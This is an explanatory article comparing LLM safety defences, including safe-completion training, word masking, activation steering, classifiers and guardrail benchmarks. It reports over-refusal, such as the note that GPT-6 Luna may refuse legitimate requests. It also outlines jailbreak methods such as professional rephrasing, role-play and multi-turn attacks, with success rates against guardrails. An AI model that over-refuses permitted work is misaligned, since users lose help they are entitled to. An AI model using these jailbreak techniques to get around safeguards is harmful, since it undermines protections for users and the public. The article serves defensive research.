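Deliberative alignment originally taught the model to decide whether to comply or refuse, and that decision could depend too heavily on how a request sounded. For example, OpenAI asked its o3 model for the electrical details needed to set off a firework material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like a dry engineering problem, but refused when OpenAI asked for the same information in slightly blunter language. An attacker could therefore get harmful information from such a model by sounding professional, without hiding the subject.

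### Rewarding help within limits

Safe-completion training keeps the reasoning but gives the model three ways to respond. If the request is harmless, the model can answer directly. If the policy restricts a subject without forbidding it, the model can give a safe completion, which offers general guidance but no operational detail. If even a partial answer would be unsafe, it can refuse, briefly explain why and suggest an alternative. In one training example, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds hidden in their bag. The model declines to advise on theft, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

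OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy required the model to refuse anything too close to advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. The user's intent still matters in some cases. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even requests for general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

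During reinforcement learning, the model writes sample replies and becomes more likely to write replies like those that earn a high reward. For each reply $i$, the reward is

$$r_i = h_i \times s_i$$

where $h_i$ is helpfulness and $s_i$ is safety, both from 0 to 1. A reply that fully follows the policy has a safety score of 1, a severe violation has a score of 0, and minor violations fall in between. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by explaining a refusal well and offering something useful instead. A reply can score highly on helpfulness in either way.

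The invented scores below show how the reward treats four possible replies to the chemist's apprentice. The last column shows what the reward would be if OpenAI averaged the two scores instead of multiplying them.

| Reply | Helpfulness, $h$ | Safety, $s$ | Reward, $h \times s$ | Average, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal: "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Full recipe for the gas | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
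| Borderline: a speech with some technical hints | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Safe partial answer: a remorseful speech without the chemistry | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, a completely unsafe reply earns nothing, however helpful it is. If they were averaged, the full recipe would earn almost as much as the flat refusal. A safe reply can earn more only by becoming more helpful, so multiplying the scores also trains the model to improve on the flat refusal. When a direct answer would break the policy, a clear explanation and a good alternative are the main way to earn a high reward.

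However, the formula does not make the policy an absolute limit. In the table, the borderline speech has a combined score four times that of the flat refusal. A slightly less risky version with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would score 0.63, higher than even the safe partial answer. Whether training produces safe behaviour therefore depends on how sharply the safety score falls when a reply begins to give away dangerous detail.

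Other researchers keep firm refusals but try to improve the rest of the reply. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on training models to offer explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method instead uses steering to make replies more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### How it compares with refusal training

OpenAI tested safe-completion training with two pairs of models. The first pair had the same architecture, original training data and amount of safety training, in a setup similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The only intended difference was that one model learned to refuse and the other learned to give safe completions. The second pair was two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. That comparison is closer to real use, but the models also differed in architecture, training data and general ability.

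The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, around two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model judged whether each reply followed OpenAI's policy and, if it did, scored its helpfulness from 1 to 4. OpenAI also sorted the prompts into harmless, malicious and dual-use (requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose).

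In the matched pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, where intent is hardest to judge, and left it about the same on the others. GPT-5 Thinking's advantage over o3 was much larger, at 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but some of that may come from other differences between the two models.

Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on the four-point scale. A flat refusal scores 1, a reply that adds safety advice scores 2, and one that offers a suitable alternative can score 3. A model could therefore gain a point or more by refusing more usefully, without giving malicious users more of what they wanted.

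The matched safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the model trained to refuse in one case, malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. OpenAI says the extra failures were probably less serious. That would fit the reward, which gives partial credit to a helpful reply with a minor violation.

OpenAI also had human reviewers compare the models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers assessed each pair of replies, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote which reply. Their assessments are therefore a useful check on the automated safety scores, because the policy had shaped both those scores and the training.

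| Human comparison | Replies rated safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Matched pair: safe-completion training | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Released models: o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Released models: GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The matched pair differs little in safety but a lot in helpfulness. Reviewers called 17% of the helpfulness comparisons ties. Safe-completion training also cut by a third the share of replies that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. When reviewers weighed safety and helpfulness together, they preferred the safe-completion model much more often.

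OpenAI ran a separate test with 620 prompts related to biological weapons, including some harmless questions that only looked dangerous. In the matched pair, the safe-completion model was as safe as the other model and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. Among the replies that failed the safety test, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking's failures tended to be milder, which could matter a great deal in biology, where the danger depends on how much usable detail a reply contains.

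These experiments compare two ways of training a generator, not a generator with a detector. OpenAI could have made the second comparison by adding a classifier to the matched refusal-trained model and testing it against the safe-completion model without one. The prompts also came from ordinary use of ChatGPT. Some of the users were malicious, but the test was not designed to measure what a determined attacker could extract after many attempts.

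### Safe completions since GPT-5

OpenAI says all the original GPT-5 models used safe completions, and it has kept the approach since. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same, and its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) described a similar approach for that model.

The main score in the "Safe Completions" section of the GPT-6 Astra system card, from September 2026, is the share of cases in which the model's reply and actions do not break the safety policy. A flat refusal would usually pass, so a high score alone does not show that the model has learned to give useful partial answers. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals separately.

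Its biology results include both measures, for the model without outside classifiers.

| Biology prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk: safe replies | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use: safe replies | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Harmless: no over-refusal | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

Astra was much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on dangerous prompts, but it refused 2.2% of harmless ones, up from 1.1%. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found a similar pattern when it tested the models with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. SecureBio counts replies that avoid giving a substantive answer as refusals. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that the other replies varied in how risky they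 were. A refusal rate is therefore a crude way to assess a model trained to give partial answers.

The largest gains were against jailbreaks. On a fixed set of attacks seeking high-risk biological information, Astra on its own refused to give unsafe help 97.3% of the time, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For cybersecurity, the refusal rate rose from 59% to 91.5%. The comparison is biased in Astra's favour because OpenAI had used attacking models to write prompts that would beat its earlier models. To check whether the improvement extended to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model it had not used to create training data.

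OpenAI credits these gains to new training against adversarial inputs, so they are not evidence that the safe-completion reward itself resists jailbreaks. They do show that training can make a generator far harder to attack without an outside classifier. However, OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Luna, its smaller and cheaper model, may owe some of its higher jailbreak scores to a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

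Training also allows one generator to follow different limits for different people. OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter rules on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and dangerous challenges when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. Astra followed the rules for teenagers better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories OpenAI tested. OpenAI's training also aims to teach the model to encourage a troubled user to talk to a parent or counsellor. A separate classifier could use a lower threshold for teenagers, but it could not teach the model to respond in this way.

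Despite these advances, OpenAI still runs its classifiers alongside the trained model, and also checks for misuse afterwards.

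## The case for repairing the reply as it is generated

An operator can also correct an unsafe reply as the model generates it, without retraining the model. Mehrabi and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as an alternative to the non sequitur defence. They accepted that changing the subject almost always prevents a toxic reply, but objected that it breaks the flow of the conversation. This can also affect users with no hostile intent, who may accidentally write a message that would trigger a toxic reply.

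### Masking the words that provoked the reply

Suppose a user is chatting about gardening and writes, "My neighbour never mows his lawn, the lazy slob." The chatbot drafts the reply "He sounds like an idiot." The defence then goes through these steps:

1. A toxicity classifier checks the draft and flags it.
2. An explanation tool estimates how much each word of the draft contributed to the classifier's verdict, and picks out "idiot".
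3. Another tool estimates which word in the user's message did most to make the model write "idiot", and picks out "slob".
4. The system masks "slob", and the model writes a new reply to what is left of the message.
5. The classifier checks the new reply. If it is still toxic, the system masks more words and tries again.

The new reply might be "Maybe he's too busy to mow it." The user never sees the first draft, and the conversation is still about the neighbour's lawn.

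The team tested the defence on DialoGPT, an early chatbot model, which wrote both sides of 100 conversations. Half started from neutral topics and half from more sensitive ones taken from Reddit. On the third of ten turns, one side sent an automatically generated message meant to provoke a toxic reply. These messages usually sounded natural.

Masking and the non sequitur both removed every toxic reply, as measured by Toxic-bert, the classifier that the defence itself used. Masking one word was enough against all but one of the attack methods. For the exception, one word was enough in almost 90% of cases, and the other cases needed up to three.

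The choice of which word to mask made a large difference. The attacks were built around particular trigger words, so the team also tried masking only those, although a real defender would not know what they were. This removed between 0% and 77% of the toxic replies, depending on the attack. Other words in the message sometimes contributed more to the toxic reply than the trigger did.

Paid raters then judged 27 conversations for each of the three defences, with three people rating each conversation. The full masking method scored highest on relevance and fluency. Its relevance ratings were mostly moderate to good, while the non sequitur's were poor. The sample is small, but the relevance result is easy to believe because the non sequitur picks its topic at random.

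### How far to trust the result

The perfect safety score comes from the same classifier that determines when the system can stop masking words. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, avoided this problem by filtering replies with one classifier and scoring them with another.

Mehrabi and colleagues also checked their results with other classifiers and found smaller gains. In a separate test, they had GPT-2, an early language model, continue 100,000 pieces of text. One round of masking cut the number of toxic outputs by 81% according to Toxic-bert, but by only 31% according to Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring service, and 23% according to the classifier from Facebook's two-stage chatbot. Toxic-bert was the least sensitive of the three, so the repair would not have started on some outputs that the others classified as toxic. The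 team found that Perspective API agreed most closely with people, so its 31% is the most informative figure.

The team also attacked DialoGPT by hand. These attacks produced a toxic reply 10% of the time, and one round of masking reduced toxic replies by 70%.

Generating the reply again without masking anything might have worked nearly as well, because a language model usually picks its tokens partly at random and its second reply to the same message may be harmless. Welbl and colleagues had a model write up to four continuations of a text and stop at the first that their filter scored as safe. On toxic prompts, this cut the chance that at least one of 25 results was toxic from 87% to 31%. Mehrabi and colleagues did not compare masking with trying again, so their experiment does not establish how much of the benefit came from finding the word that triggered the harmful reply.

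They also did not measure the effect on harmless conversations. A false alarm should do less damage than it would with a non sequitur, because the user gets another attempt at an answer instead of a new topic. But masking could hide the word that the conversation is about. Welbl and colleagues note that toxicity classifiers can react to the mere mention of a group, such as the word "gay". They found that reducing toxicity made language models worse at handling text about marginalised groups or in their dialects. If a user mentions being gay and the classifier flags a friendly reply for repeating the word, the system might mask the word and answer as though the user had never said it.

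Finally, the method relies on identifying a word that makes the reply toxic, and Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when no single word does so, as in a patronising reply that contains no insults. The chemist's recipe for poison gas presents the same difficulty, since it could consist entirely of chemical names and quantities.

### Weakening words instead of removing them

*Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) adapted the search for the words responsible for an attack to deal with harmful instructions. Many successful jailbreaks make the model begin by agreeing, with a phrase such as "Sure, here's…". Before the model writes anything, the method therefore looks for the words in the user's message that do most to make it agree.

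It starts from the probability that the model would reply, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." It then measures how strongly this probability depends on each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model:

$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x) \right\rVert_2$$

Here $x$ is the whole message, $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $y$ is the agreeing sentence. A high value means a small change to the token's embedding would greatly change the chance of agreement. In the play about the chemist, the most influential words might be the instructions to stay in character.

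The system multiplies the embeddings of the most influential tokens by a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 0 would effectively delete the tokens, which earlier research found worked against attacks but damaged replies to harmless requests. A number above 0 preserves some of their meaning, which matters because the system weakens a fixed share of the tokens in every message, whether or not it is an attack. The system therefore doesn't need a classifier to recognise attacks, but it makes replies to harmless requests somewhat worse.

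Hu and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, against six types of attack. It defended against all of them while largely preserving the quality of answers to harmless questions. The method adds one query to the model for each message.

### Changing the activations

Masking and weakening words both change the model's input. Steering changes the activations that the model computes from that input. The usual method adds a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations at a chosen layer:

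$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. To get a steering vector for refusal, a developer can average the activations for requests the model refuses and subtract the average for requests it answers. Adding this vector makes a refusal more likely.

Steering does not change the weights, so an operator can adjust it or switch it off without retraining. But it requires access to the activations, which customers of a company-hosted model do not normally have.

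Early results were modest. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues tested a method that moved a model's activations away from patterns that a small classifier associated with toxicity. On toxic prompts, it cut the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 attempts from 87% to 76%. This was a far smaller reduction than their filter achieved by rejecting toxic outputs and generating new ones.

Steering can also do serious damage when applied to the wrong message. *ALTSTEER* tested an existing method called CAST, which adds a refusal vector when a message matches a learned pattern. CAST misclassified many maths problems as harmful requests, and with it switched on, Meta's Llama 3.1 fell from 74.6% to 0.4% on GSM8K, a test of school maths. Steering for a harmless purpose can also make a model easier to jailbreak, according to research cited in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026).

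### Adjusting the model's own computation

In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid a fixed steering vector because different kinds of jailbreak produce different activation patterns. Their system monitors the model's attention, the weight the model gives each earlier token when computing the next one. When attention becomes unusually spread out, the system shrinks or reverses one layer's contribution.

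The measure of spread is normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $K$ is the number of earlier tokens considered, and $p_i$ is the share of attention that token $i$ receives. $H$ is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when every token receives the same share. Some harmless messages produce widely spread attention, and some attacks produce concentrated attention. The system therefore measures the spread at the end of the user's message and uses it as the baseline for the reply.

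As the model writes, the system converts any rise above this baseline into a score between 0 and 1. It then smooths the score over successive tokens to get a control signal, $C_t$. Each layer of the model normally adds an update to the activations passing through it. At the chosen layer, the system multiplies the update for the most recent tokens by

$$\omega_t = \max(-1,\; 1 - \beta C_t)$$

The team set $\beta$ to 9 by default. If the spread stays level with the baseline, $C_t$ settles at about 0.0025, and the layer keeps about 98% of its update. When $C_t$ reaches 0.11, the update disappears. Above about 0.22, the system subtracts the full update instead of adding it. Without this reversal, the defence blocked only 41.7% of attacks on Llama 3.1, barely more than the 38.1% blocked with no defence.

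The main tests used seven jailbreak methods, including role-play, coded messages, requests in other languages and requests hidden in fictional scenarios. GPT-4o judged the replies. The team measured over-refusal on two sets of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

| Model | Attacks blocked, no defence | Attacks blocked, TERM | Over-refusal, no defence | Over-refusal, TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
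| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.14% | 97.00% | 5.60% | 1.43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.43% | 98.43% | 5.00% | 0.60% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.29% | 89.29% | 13.73% | 6.77% |

On all three models, TERM blocked more attacks on average than seven other defences and had the lowest over-refusal rate. It slowed Llama 3.1 only slightly, to about 45 tokens per second, or 94.3% of its normal speed. A 300-token reply would take about 0.4 seconds longer.

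The gains were less consistent on other models. TERM raised the share of attacks blocked from 44.6% to 87% on Qwen3 1.7B, but only from 66.7% to 68.4% on the larger Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 14B blocked more attacks with TERM, but its over-refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. On that model, TERM stopped 15.9% of the attack prompts from working, but 8.6% that the model had previously blocked began to work. TERM also lowered the GSM8K scores of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 by 2.7 and 3.8 percentage points.

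It is not clear why the method works. The team tested a slightly different version of the control signal as a detector, mostly at different layers and with a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, and it caught almost none of the attack prompts. A variant with an adjusted direction caught 77.3% within 32 steps, but that variant does not control the defence. TERM's success may therefore depend less on recognising attacks than on how the model reacts when the system alters the layer. In examples from Llama 3.1, the alteration moved activations towards refusal on harmful prompts and away from it on harmless ones, but the examples do not explain why.

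TERM's replies are far from what Mehrabi and colleagues wanted. One reply in the team's examples of blocked attacks is "I can't help you with that," which a user could easily mistake for a canned reply.

### Making a refusal constructive

ALTSTEER pursues an aim similar to that of safe-completion training by steering the model first to refuse and then to offer something useful.

Before steering, the system compares the activations at the end of the user's message with a refusal vector at every layer. It steers only if the average similarity is above zero. The vector comes from comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. Because both groups were harmful, the difference should reflect refusal more than subject matter.

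To build a vector for constructive help, the team had the model refuse the same harmful requests in two styles. One was a single sentence of refusal, and the other added a reason and a safe alternative. The difference between the average activations gives the "alternative" vector, from which the team removes any overlap with the refusal vector. Both vectors then act on the reply, with strengths that change as the model writes:

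$$h'_i = h_i + \lambda_{\text{ref}}(i)\,v_{\text{ref}} + \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i)\,v_{\text{alt}}$$

$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{ref}}^{(0)}\left(1 - \sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{alt}}^{(0)}\left(1 + \sqrt{i/T}\right)$$

Here $i$ is the position in the reply, and $T$ is the maximum length, 512 tokens. For Llama 3.1, the refusal strength starts at 1.5 and the alternative strength at 1. After 128 tokens, the refusal strength has fallen to 0.75 and the alternative strength has risen to 1.5. In one of the team's examples, a user asks for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. The steered model declines, then offers to explain how to find and report vulnerabilities responsibly.

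The team tested ALTSTEER on four sets of harmful requests, and on harmless requests that could be mistaken for dangerous ones.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | With ALTSTEER | Qwen2.5 7B | With ALTSTEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got an alternative | 24.5% | 74.6% | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| Alternatives that leaked harmful information | 8.6% | 18.0% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| Harmful requests that got a safe alternative | 22.4% | 61.1% | 84.3% | 83.1% |
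| Harmless requests answered | 93.6% | 93.6% | 96.8% | 95.2% |

Llama 3.1 became much more constructive, with no increase in over-refusal. Its refusal rate fell by at most 1.2 percentage points on any of the harmful sets. Qwen2.5 already offered alternatives to most harmful requests, so it had little to gain, and its share of safe alternatives fell slightly.

The gain on Llama 3.1 came with a loss of safety. The model offered more alternatives, and a larger share of them leaked harmful information. Together, the figures mean that the share of harmful requests answered with a leaking alternative rose from about 2% to about 13%. That rate would be hard to accept for requests for weapons instructions. The opening refusal helps limit the leaks. With only the alternative vector, 24.9% of the alternatives leaked harmful information, compared with 18% with both vectors.

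ALTSTEER's main advantage over rewriting is that the model generates only one reply. The team compared ALTSTEER with a simple system that detects a bare refusal and asks the model to rewrite it more helpfully. On Llama 3.1, rewriting produced more refusals with alternatives on three of the four harmful sets and the same number on the fourth. But rewriting needed an average of 1.6 model calls per message instead of one.

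Whether ALTSTEER steers a reply depends on the model's existing tendency to refuse. On Llama 3.1, the check triggered steering for only 76.5% of harmful requests, even though the test sets did not use the elaborate disguises in TERM's tests. If the play about the chemist led the model to process a poison-gas question as ordinary fiction, the activations might not resemble a refusal closely enough to trigger steering. ALTSTEER is therefore better suited to improving refusals the model would probably have given anyway than to stopping a jailbreak that has already suppressed the refusal.

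## Which protects better on the same model and the same attacks

A fair comparison between a detector and a retrained generator needs the same model, the same attacks and the same judges. Both defences should also share a definition of unsafe, or one may do better only because it had the better classifier. Xu and colleagues met these conditions in 2020. They used one safety classifier with one chatbot, first as a filter and then to label training data.

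### One classifier, used two ways

The chatbot was a version of Facebook's BlenderBot with 2.7 billion weights. It had learned from 1.5 billion examples of Reddit discussion, then from smaller sets of conversations that paid workers wrote to demonstrate personality, empathy and general knowledge. It had no safety training and tended to agree with people. When a user mentioned going to the park to take people's belongings while they weren't looking, it replied, "That sounds like a lot of fun."

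The classifier was a separate network about a tenth of that size. The team trained it on about 150,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks and on offensive messages from other sources, including 16,000 that people had written to fool earlier classifiers.

Both defences used non sequiturs. To build safety into the existing chatbot, the team trained it further on a mixture of ordinary conversations and flagged examples whose replies had been replaced with non sequiturs.

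The team collected attacks by paying crowdworkers to chat with several bots and goad them into saying something unsafe. Many workers began by swearing, which existing classifiers catch easily. When the team suggested open questions about sensitive subjects instead, the workers' messages became less offensive, but the bots gave unsafe replies more often. Conversations lasted about 14 messages, and workers succeeded more often later in each one, probably because they had found that bot's weaknesses by then.

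The test used 180 of these conversations, 30 from attacks on each of six bots, which the team kept out of the training data. Two bots were two-stage models, two had baked-in safety and two had neither, so the attacks were not all aimed at one method. Human raters judged every system's replies to the same set. The team also repeated the comparison with a larger classifier, trained partly on text that an earlier classifier had labelled.

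| Defence | Replies judged safe | Replies most people would probably find unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 12.2% |
| Classifier as a second stage | 87.2% | 3.3% |
| Same classifier, baked in | 75.6% | 7.8% |
| Larger classifier as a second stage | 83.9% | 3.3% |
| Same larger classifier, baked in | 78.3% | 9.4% |
| Classifier trained on adversarial dialogues, as a second stage | 94.4% | 0.6% |

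The undefended chatbot gave 81 unsafe replies. Adding the first classifier as a second stage reduced that to 23, while baking the same classifier into the chatbot reduced it only to 44.

### How certain the gap is

A test of 180 conversations leaves room for chance. If a system gives safe replies in a proportion $p$ of $n$ conversations, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

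The margin of error is plus or minus 4.9 percentage points for the two-stage model's 87.2% and 6.3 points for the baked-in model's 75.6%. The margin for the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, or about 8 points. The measured gap is 11.6 points, so the true gap probably lies between 4 and 20.

With the larger classifier, the gap shrinks to 5.6 points, again with a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance could explain all of it. These margins treat the two systems' results as independent, but both systems answered the same conversations, so comparing the conversations where only one of them failed would probably be more precise. The second stage looks safer, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

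Part of the two-stage model's advantage probably comes from examining the reply the chatbot has written, while a baked-in model has to learn from the conversation alone when its next reply would be unsafe.

Baked-in habits may also depend on the setting in which the model learned them. The team trained another version from scratch on Reddit data that included non sequiturs. On Reddit test discussions, this model changed the subject 97.2% of the time, far more often than the content could justify. On everyday conversations between crowdworkers, it did so only 0.4% of the time. In the adversarial test, only 68.3% of its replies were safe. The model seems to have learned to change the subject when a discussion looked like Reddit, whether or not the discussion was dangerous.

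Further training can also undo baked-in safety. In a smaller chatbot trained this way, an automatic classifier flagged 0.05% of replies after the first round of training. After a second round on ordinary conversations, it flagged 13.2%, close to the 15.9% for a model with no safety measures after its first round. Mixing many non sequiturs into the second round reduced the rate to 0.2%. A separate safety classifier avoids this problem because retraining the chatbot doesn't change it.

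Other ways of changing the generator did worse. Blocking listed words as the chatbot wrote lowered the share of flagged replies on Reddit discussions from 10.0% to 7.9% at best, because the chatbot could still combine inoffensive words into offensive replies. A smaller model trained to write in a calm style gave 60.0% safe replies in the adversarial test, compared with 62.2% for the same kind of model with no style set.

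The 94.4% result depends heavily on the classifier. An older 2019 classifier gave only 78.2% safe replies as a second stage, about the same as the baked-in models. The best classifier was trained on other conversations from the same collection as the test, so the attacks were of a familiar kind. The team did not report a baked-in model that used this classifier's labels, so comparing 94.4% with 75.6% mixes the effect of a better classifier with the effect of using it as a filter.

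Even the best classifier missed some replies that contained no offensive words. For example, when a user asked whether the bot had a least favourite country, the two-stage model answered that it lived in the United States and hated it there.

### What the defences did to ordinary conversation

Xu and colleagues also had people chat normally with each system. Raters then compared these conversations with ones from the undefended chatbot and chose which bot they would rather talk to at length.

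| Defence | Raters who preferred it to no defence | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier as a second stage | 45% | 2.6% |
| Same classifier, baked in | 46% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained classifier as a second stage | 47% | 0.3% |
| Baked-in safety with a bland canned reply | 40% (significant loss) | Not applicable |
| Topic filter as a second stage | 37% (significant loss) | 8.0% |
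| Adversarially trained classifier plus topic filter | 51% | 4.8% |

Neither main method differed significantly from the undefended chatbot, but the bland canned reply made the bot less appealing. The team suggests that non sequiturs do better because they give people something new to talk about.

The topic filter changed the subject whenever a conversation turned to politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, sex or relationships. Raters clearly disfavoured it on its own, but they were evenly split when the team combined it with the first safety classifier, even though the bot still changed the subject 8.0% of the time. The team could not explain this result, which suggests that small differences in the preference scores mean little.

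The similar scores for the main methods are also unsurprising. A defence that acts in fewer than 3% of replies leaves most of an ordinary conversation unchanged, so raters were mostly comparing the same chatbot with itself. The scores show that both defences can operate without disrupting friendly conversation, but not how people feel when a defence interrupts them.

For a small-talk chatbot in 2020, the two-stage model gave more protection without measurably worsening the conversation. The team recommended it and called matching its safety through training an important next step.

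### Discarding the worst replies or learning to avoid them

Two years later, Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison with much larger assistants, of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The safety scorer, again used in two ways, was a preference model trained on crowdworkers' choices of the more harmful of two replies.

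The first defence was rejection sampling. For each message, the assistant generated 16 replies, the preference model ranked them, and the system kept the two least harmful. It needed two because the attackers saw a pair of replies each turn and picked the more harmful one. This is a form of detection-based defence, although it replaces rejected replies with others from the same assistant instead of a canned reply. The second defence was reinforcement learning with the same preference model.

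In total, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on these assistants and on two comparison models. The team assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which one they were attacking. Afterwards, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

By these ratings, rejection sampling made the assistant the hardest to attack. By the preference model's scores, however, the trained assistants became safer as they grew, and at 52 billion weights there was no difference between the two defences. The paper charts these results but does not list a success rate for each model.

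Neither measure shows conclusively which defence protects better. Both defences used the preference model to choose or shape their replies, so its scores were likely to be biased in their favour. The workers' ratings don't have this problem, but they are subjective. When reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, they often disagreed with the attackers, and with one another, about whether an attack had succeeded.

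Ganguli and colleagues believe rejection sampling may have resisted attacks because its replies tended to be evasive, which made them harmless. The least harmful of 16 replies will often be the most noncommittal, even though this preference model was also trained to favour helpfulness. Part of rejection sampling's advantage may therefore have come from giving less useful replies.

Rejection sampling also makes each message more expensive to answer because the model must generate 16 replies, while reinforcement learning is expensive during training but adds nothing to the cost of each reply.

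Giving the assistant 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation had reduced toxicity in earlier tests with fixed prompts, but it made no clear difference against people who could adapt their questions. In informal tests, the team also got offensive output from the trained assistant by asking it to play a malevolent character, much like the chemist in the play. The crowdworkers' attacks did not include this technique, so the main results may overstate how well the trained assistant would resist a skilled attacker.

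### Newer detectors on two models

These two comparisons predate modern jailbreaks, and both kinds of defence have improved since. In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 13 setups of guardrails, their term for defences added around a model without retraining it. They used nine attack methods on two downloadable models, Llama 3 8B and the older Vicuna 13B. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

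| Guardrail | Attack success on Llama 3 8B | Attack success on Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 62.3% |
| GuardReasoner, checking the message | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| WildGuard, checking the message | 14.3% | 18.5% |
| Prompt Guard, checking the message | 16.3% | 34.3% |
| Llama Guard, checking the reply | 22.5% | 50.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 53.7% |

These are averages over the nine attacks. For undefended Vicuna, the paper prints an average of 64.9%, but its nine separate figures average 62.3%.

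The first four guardrails in the table are safety classifiers. GuardReasoner, the most effective, is a language model that reasons step by step before classifying the text. SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of the message and takes a vote among the replies. On Llama 3, it did worse than no defence, largely because it made one of the multi-turn attacks far more successful.

Another multi-turn attack, X-Teaming, which uses several cooperating AI agents, has a large effect on all the averages. It got past most of the guardrails more than 90% of the time on both models. When X-Teaming is excluded, GuardReasoner cut average attack success from about 58% to 6% on Vicuna and from about 15% to 4% on Llama 3.

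The study did not include a retrained generator, but its two models allow a rough comparison because Vicuna's own safety training is much weaker than Llama 3's. Vicuna was less safe than undefended Llama 3 with eight of the 13 guardrail setups but safer with the other five, so a good detector could more than make up for weak safety training. This is much weaker evidence than the 2020 experiment, because the models also differ in size and design and several attacks were specific to each model.

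Prompt Guard let through almost the same share of attacks on both models, 59.7% for Llama 3 and 59.6% for Vicuna, yet attacks succeeded about twice as often on Vicuna. Llama 3 must have resisted many more of the attacks that the filter missed. A low attack success rate for a guarded model may therefore be due in large part to the model's own training, and not only to the detector.

### The price in false alarms and delay

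Wang and colleagues measured false alarms on harmless requests from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions, and OR-Bench, whose requests only look toxic. A version of SelfDefend, which asks a language model to pick out harmful parts of the message, did worst on OR-Bench, flagging 22.1% of the requests.

WildGuard flagged more than 10% of OR-Bench when it checked only the message, but less than 5% when it also checked the reply. For example, a question about poisons may look alarming on its own, but the reply may be about keeping pets safe. Waiting for the reply takes longer, however, while checking only the message saves time whenever the check blocks a request.

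Most of the guardrails added no more than about half a second of delay. GuardReasoner, which gave the best protection in this study, was among the slowest and used the most memory.

### What the 2026 studies add

*Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* uses the protected model's own safety training to detect attacks, which makes the distinction between detector and generator less clear. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) observe that attackers usually need many attempts to find a wording that works. They reason that a successful jailbreak is therefore fragile, and that a small change should often make the model refuse again.

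One detection-based defence adds noise to the embeddings of a few tokens in the message, then checks whether the model refuses. If it doesn't, the system tries different noise, up to a fixed number of attempts. It treats the message as a jailbreak if any attempt produces a refusal, which rarely happens with harmless messages.

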